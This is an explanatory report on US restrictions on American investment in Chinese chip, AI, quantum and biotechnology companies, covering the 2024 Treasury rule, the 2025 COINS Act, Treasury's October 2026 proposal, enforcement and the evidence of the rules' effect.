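Suppose a US pension fund commits $50 million to a venture fund organised and run in China. The commitment is far above the $2 million limit, so the pension fund should ask for a contractual assurance. Without one, the rule covers its investment if it knows that the venture fund will probably invest in Chinese chips, quantum technology or AI, and the venture fund then makes a covered investment. If that investment is in an advanced chipmaker, the pension fund has taken part in a prohibited deal that it did not choose. It is less clear whether the rule applies when the venture fund has a general mandate, because its managers may not know themselves whether they will buy an AI company. If the Chinese managers had organised their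 fund in Delaware, it would be a US person and would have to comply with the rule itself.

The rule excepts an index fund's purchase of shares in a listed Chinese chipmaker, even one that makes the most advanced chips in China, because the shares are publicly traded and give the fund no special rights. The fund must still check the NS-CMIC List, which bars it from buying SMIC.

An American fund invests in a private Chinese start-up whose only model is a general-purpose chatbot, not intended for any of the uses in the table. If the model has 7 billion parameters and the start-up trained it on 2 trillion tokens, training took about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and the fund need not report the deal. If it has 70 billion parameters and the start-up used 15 trillion tokens, the fund must report the deal. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, training took about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, and the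 rule prohibits the deal. If the start-up instead makes a small model for controlling robots, the fund must report the deal however little compute the training took.

Many start-ups raise money to train a bigger model. For joint ventures, the rule expressly covers work the partners plan to do, but for share purchases it refers to a company that "engages in" covered work. A fund might therefore be allowed to buy shares before the larger training run. But the definition of "develop" includes design, so a company that has begun designing the larger model may already be covered. If the fund buys more shares after the run, the purchase is a new deal and is prohibited. The fund does not have to sell its earlier shares just because the start-up has grown.

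If a start-up modifies a model that another developer trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and adds only a few more, the text of the rule does not make clear whether the original training counts.

### Notifications and enforcement

Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). They came from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks, entrepreneurs and individual investors, and all concerned chips or AI. The rule has no notifiable category for quantum technology, so an investor would have to report a quantum deal only if they learned after making it that it was prohibited. The number of notifications is hard to interpret without knowing how many deals investors should have reported. It could be low because Americans stopped investing, because the exceptions cover most of their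 investments, or because some investors did not file.

Treasury makes its own inquiries as well as receiving reports. By May 2025 it was pursuing possible violations, according to the law firm Cooley's *US Outbound Investment Enforcement Is Now Live* (2025). Another firm, Torres Trade Law, had heard multiple reports of Treasury asking venture capital and private equity firms about particular investments.

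One of these inquiries became public in May 2025, when Semafor reported that Treasury was looking into an investment by Benchmark, a Californian venture firm, in Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes an AI agent. Manus had built its agent on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. The rule's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include an application that runs on another company's model. But a company counts as developing an AI system only if it does something like designing or substantively modifying the underlying model. A company that only writes software around a model could therefore fall outside the rule, however capable its product. That would be harder to argue for a company that fine-tunes the model for a commercial product, because the rule's allowance for fine-tuning covers only internal, non-commercial use.

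## The 2025 statute, the wider rule proposed in 2026, and the evidence of effect

The 2024 rule depends on an emergency declaration that lapses unless the president renews it each year. Congress gave the programme a firmer basis on 18 December 2025, when the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act) became law as part of the annual defence authorisation act. The COINS Act adds a title on outbound investment to the Defense Production Act of 1950, so Treasury will no longer need a declared emergency to restrict American investment abroad.

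Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on investments*, the Act expires after seven years, in December 2032, and the Treasury Secretary "may" prohibit investments but is not required to. Treasury must, however, issue regulations within 450 days of the Act's enactment, which makes 13 March 2027 the deadline for a final rule.

### What the Act changed

The Act adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, in some accounts, Venezuela to the countries of concern. The law firm Covington (2025) includes Venezuela in its summary of the Act, but another firm, Wiley, omits it from its summary of Treasury's proposed regulations, *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). They probably differ because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* cover Venezuela only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", and US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. Covington expects adding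 these countries to have little effect because sanctions already keep most American investors out of them.

The Act also adds two fields, supercomputing and hypersonic systems (vehicles that travel at more than five times the speed of sound). The 2024 rule already covered the fastest supercomputers, so only hypersonics is entirely new. Earlier versions of the bill contained technical limits for each technology, but Congress removed them and left Treasury to set the limits. Treasury can also add fields after consulting congressional committees and the public.

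The change to the definition of a Chinese company may matter more. For companies based outside China, the main test in the 2024 rule is whether Chinese owners hold at least 50%. The Act also covers companies "subject to the direction or control" of Chinese entities. Covington gives the example of a chipmaker that is 15% owned by a Chinese company with a representative on its board. An American can normally invest in it freely under the 2024 rule. The Act requires the investor to work out whether the Chinese shareholder controls the chipmaker, but does not define control.

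Congress also made some changes that help investors. It exempted banks that briefly hold shares while underwriting an offering, which Treasury had refused to do. The Act provides for Treasury to give non-binding opinions on particular questions and allows it to publish a database of covered companies. Covington reports that the hardest part of complying in the rule's first 11 months was getting answers from Treasury, which had issued no new guidance since May 2025. The database would be of limited use because it need not be complete, and a company's absence from it would not make an investment safe.

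Congress authorised spending of $150 million on the programme in each of two fiscal years, but it has to provide the money separately. By comparison, the committee that reviews foreign purchases of American companies had about $45 million in 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025).

### Whole sectors or named companies

In 2018 Congress considered restricting outbound investment while reforming the review of foreign purchases, but it weakened or dropped the restrictions, partly under pressure from business, and tightened export controls instead. The Congressional Research Service describes several kinds of later bill, including one that would have required approval for each deal. Lawmakers mainly disagreed over whether to restrict investment in whole technologies or impose sanctions on named companies.

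The *Preventing Adversaries from Developing Critical Capabilities Act* took the sector approach, requiring the president to publish a list of technologies and then ban American investment in them. Supporters could point out that officials don't know every company that matters. Congress eventually adopted this reasoning in the COINS Act, which refers to "countless known and unknown entities" developing technologies with military uses.

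According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), opponents of new investment rules argued that the government could deal with the risks through existing sanctions and export controls. Sanctions on named companies help investors, who can look up a name far more easily than they can judge whether a factory's packaging process is advanced. Such sanctions also leave the investigating to the government. But a list can miss the affiliates of companies already on it, as the Select Committee's index fund survey showed.

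The COINS Act restricts investment by technology, through Treasury's programme, and by company. A separate part of the Act lets the president bar Americans from buying significant amounts of a Chinese company's shares or debt if the company knowingly does significant work in defence or surveillance technology. This power could reach index funds. Treasury's programme could not easily do so, because Congress wrote an exception for publicly traded securities into the statute.

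The Act requires Treasury to write rules, but it does not require the president to sanction anyone. Covington notes that the sanctions power largely repeats authority the president already had, and is weaker than in earlier bills, which would have let the government freeze a company's property. The Act adds some political pressure by requiring the president to report by December 2027 on whether companies on five other government lists belong on the NS-CMIC List.

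John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, said the law would help stop the savings of "American retirees and investors" from building up China's military, according to Kharon, a company that sells sanctions data. Senator Dan Sullivan, another supporter, said Congress had to "instill some sense of patriotism into Wall Street", in a statement published by the Office of Senator John Cornyn (2025). Both seem to have had large financial institutions in mind, but those institutions can still buy most listed Chinese shares unless the president uses the sanctions power.

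### The October 2026 proposal

Treasury published its draft regulations on 22 October 2026, but the 2024 rule still applies. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and Treasury will set the starting date in the final version. Wiley notes that the new rules would not apply retroactively.

Most of the detail below on the 2026 proposal comes from Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) and WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

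| Subject | 2024 rule (in force) | 2026 proposal (not in force) |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Prohibited or notifiable, depending on the system's purpose and training compute | Prohibited if the company develops any AI system, which Treasury now calls "super intelligence" |
| Chips | Advanced design, fabrication and packaging prohibited, along with chipmaking machines; other chips notifiable | Also prohibits inputs for deep ultraviolet lithography, high-bandwidth memory, radiation-hardened chips, more compound semiconductors and optical parts for data centres; other chips stay notifiable |
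| Biotechnology | Not covered as a field | Prohibited across much of drug development, biofuels, gene sequencing, laboratory automation and brain-computer interfaces |
| Chinese control | Mainly a company's location, 50% Chinese ownership, or financial dependence on Chinese companies doing covered work | Also covers companies whose management a Chinese person can direct, through shares, contracts or other means |
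| Companies on US government lists | A notifiable deal becomes prohibited if the company is on the Entity List, the NS-CMIC List or certain others | Adds the Pentagon's 1260H List and a forthcoming biotechnology list, and counts listings of affiliates and subsidiaries |
| American executives at foreign firms | Must stay out of directing prohibited deals | Must also report notifiable deals that they knowingly direct |
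| Publicly traded securities | Excepted, if the investor gets no special rights | Still excepted |

The AI ban is the most sweeping change. It would stop an American fund from investing even in a start-up with a small general-purpose chatbot, a deal the fund does not have to report today. Rhodium Group, a research firm, reads the definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including AI agents, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. A company that writes software around somebody else's model, as Manus did, would therefore be much more likely to be covered.

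Rhodium Group explains that Treasury abandoned compute limits because AI was advancing too fast for any single measure to identify advanced models. That criticism of compute limits is fair, but a blanket ban is blunt because it treats a maker of warehouse robots the same as a supplier of targeting software to the army. Treasury would also lose some information it now gets, because Americans cannot report AI deals they are no longer allowed to make.

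Biotechnology had been a less obvious candidate for a ban, but Treasury proposed to prohibit investment in companies that use biological systems to make pharmaceutical compounds, including vaccines and antibody drugs. Rhodium Group had expected Treasury to begin by requiring reports, so that it could learn about the field, and to prohibit investment in at most a few areas with clear military uses. Treasury cites the risk of biological weapons and the security of American supply chains, among other concerns. Supply-chain security is an odd reason to stop Americans from owning part of a supplier, though Treasury may fear that the investment would help China dominate drug production.

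The chip rules would change less, and might loosen in one respect. The 2024 rule prohibits investment in makers of machines for volume chip production, with no exception for older generations of chips. Rhodium Group lists equipment for older chips among the areas where investment would only have to be reported. If that reading is right, an American fund could invest in some Chinese equipment makers that are now off limits.

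The new test of control responds partly to the Manus case, according to Rhodium Group. Manus had moved to Singapore by the time Treasury examined Benchmark's investment. The proposal would cover a Singapore company whose Chinese founders own only 30% of the shares but run the business. It would also treat the place where a company does most of its work as its principal place of business, even if its formal headquarters is elsewhere. The rule would reach many Chinese biotechnology companies incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

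Wiseman and Tang (2026) report in *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* that the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000. The Act allows Treasury to set one minimum for the value of a transaction and another for the money a limited partner commits to a fund. The $50,000 figure appears to be the transaction minimum, not a cut in the $2 million limit for limited partners. An exemption this small would help individuals who invest a little in a friend's company, but hardly any venture funds.

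Treasury has clarified that the exception for publicly traded securities covers some activity connected with initial public offerings, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026). This partly settles a question that the 2024 rule left open.

Early reactions have come mostly from lawyers and policy analysts. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Wiseman and Tang that the proposal shows markets that Washington is watching what American capital helps to build. Jason Chipman, a partner at WilmerHale, expected companies to need more substantial compliance programmes. MichBio, a trade association for Michigan's bioscience companies, raised questions in *Treasury Coins Act Proposal Brings Biotech into Outbound Investment Restrictions* about partnerships abroad and financing.

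### Did the restrictions reduce American investment?

American venture investment in China fell by about 70% between 2021 and 2022, from $32.9 billion to $9.7 billion, according to PitchBook figures that Reuters reported when Biden signed the order in August 2023. The fall came before the order, so it must have had other causes, even if some investors saw restrictions coming. The totals cover every industry, so they are weak evidence about chips or AI in particular.

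There were many other causes. Beijing had cracked down on its own technology companies and made foreign listings harder, and pandemic lockdowns and a weak property market were slowing the economy. Venture funds often get their money back by selling shares after a company goes public. When fewer companies can list, the funds have less to return to their limited partners, who then have less reason to invest again.

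What happened after January 2025 is harder to determine. The U.S. Treasury received roughly 100 notifications, but there is no earlier figure to compare that with because nobody had to report such deals before. The effect of a successful ban is also hard to observe because it consists of deals that never happen.

Comparing investment before and after either date is a poor way to measure the rules' effect. Sequoia announced its split before Biden signed the order, so a comparison that starts in August 2023 would miss part of the response to political pressure. A comparison that starts in January 2025 could count earlier commitments as new investment, because investors could still pay money they had already promised to Chinese funds.

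A better test would compare American investment in Chinese chips with investment in Chinese biotechnology, which the 2024 rule does not cover as a field. If both fell by similar amounts after 2023, China's economic troubles would probably explain most of the fall. If chip investment fell much further, the restrictions would be a more likely cause. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of the investment rule from that of export controls, which also make Chinese chip companies riskier to own.

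The restrictions probably did more to keep American money from returning than to drive it out. They give funds a legal reason to avoid Chinese AI companies even when those companies look attractive again. Congress may learn more about the size of this effect from the enforcement report that Treasury must submit by June 2027.

### Can the state replace American investors?

The strongest argument against the policy is that China has enough money of its own. The third phase of the Big Fund alone is about forty times the $1.2 billion that the five firms examined by the Select Committee had invested in Chinese chip companies over more than two decades.

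The state's growing share of private-equity money does not necessarily support the argument, since a share can rise simply because other investors leave. Suppose private and foreign investors supply $21 billion of a $100 billion market and then cut back to $5 billion, while the state keeps supplying $79 billion. The state's share rises from 79% to 94%, even though it has replaced none of the withdrawn money.

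State funds may also choose different companies than American investors do. The Big Fund's first phase backed 23 companies, while Walden alone made about 140 chip investments. Losing an American venture investor might therefore hurt a young start-up more than it would hurt SMIC. However, the Big Fund also invests through other funds, and cities and provinces have their own. Those funds can reach small companies, although they may choose them partly for local jobs.

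Defenders of the restrictions reply that expertise and contacts are harder to replace than money. The best evidence for this is Lip-Bu Tan's work on the boards of SMIC and AMEC. It shows that American investors helped, but not how the companies would have done without them, since good companies might have found other advisers.

The value of this help has probably fallen, too. When Tan joined SMIC's board in 2001, few people in China had built a large chip company, but many more have now. The partners at HongShan and Jiyuan Capital also kept their experience and many of their contacts when they separated from Sequoia and GGV. A ban can stop Americans from giving new help, but Chinese investors and managers will still have what they have already learned.

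If expertise is the main concern, the 2024 rule leaves a large gap because it allows Americans to advise Chinese companies for a fee. The COINS Act may allow Treasury to close it. The Act's exception for ordinary contracts does not cover those that transfer technology or technical knowledge, and Treasury can add new kinds of transaction if they contribute to a country's military or surveillance capabilities. Restricting advice would fit the reasoning of the Outbound Order better than lowering the limit for passive limited partners, but it would be harder to enforce.

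### Other foreign investors and Beijing's response

The Congressional Research Service notes that American business groups worry foreign competitors will take whatever business American companies give up in China. The concern is most serious in biotechnology, where a European drug company can offer a Chinese partner much the same money, laboratory experience and access to markets as an American one. Rhodium Group finds that Treasury is also concerned that large American drug companies could lose access to Chinese research while European rivals keep theirs.

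Gulf investors are a different kind of substitute. In 2024 Prosperity7, a venture fund belonging to Saudi Arabia's state oil company, joined a funding round of about $400 million for the Chinese AI developer Zhipu, the Financial Times reported. One deal does not show that Gulf money is replacing American money in general. Where it is, the Chinese company may get the cash without the same help from experienced technology investors. The substitution would then matter less to anyone concerned mainly about the intangible benefits that American investors bring.

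Washington could reduce the problem by persuading its allies to adopt similar rules. The COINS Act directs the government to try, and Rhodium Group expects it to press its partners through trade agreements. Allies whose companies stand to gain when Americans don't invest will need a good reason to agree.

China is also building its own controls on outbound investment. *China's New Outbound Investment Rule Reshapes Deal Risk*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Freshfields, describes a new Chinese regulation with a broad national security review and penalties that can apply to individuals. If a Chinese founder moves a start-up to Singapore to seek American money, Beijing might object to the move, and the company might still count as Chinese under Treasury's proposal. If such deals become rarer, it will be difficult to tell which government's rules caused the decline.
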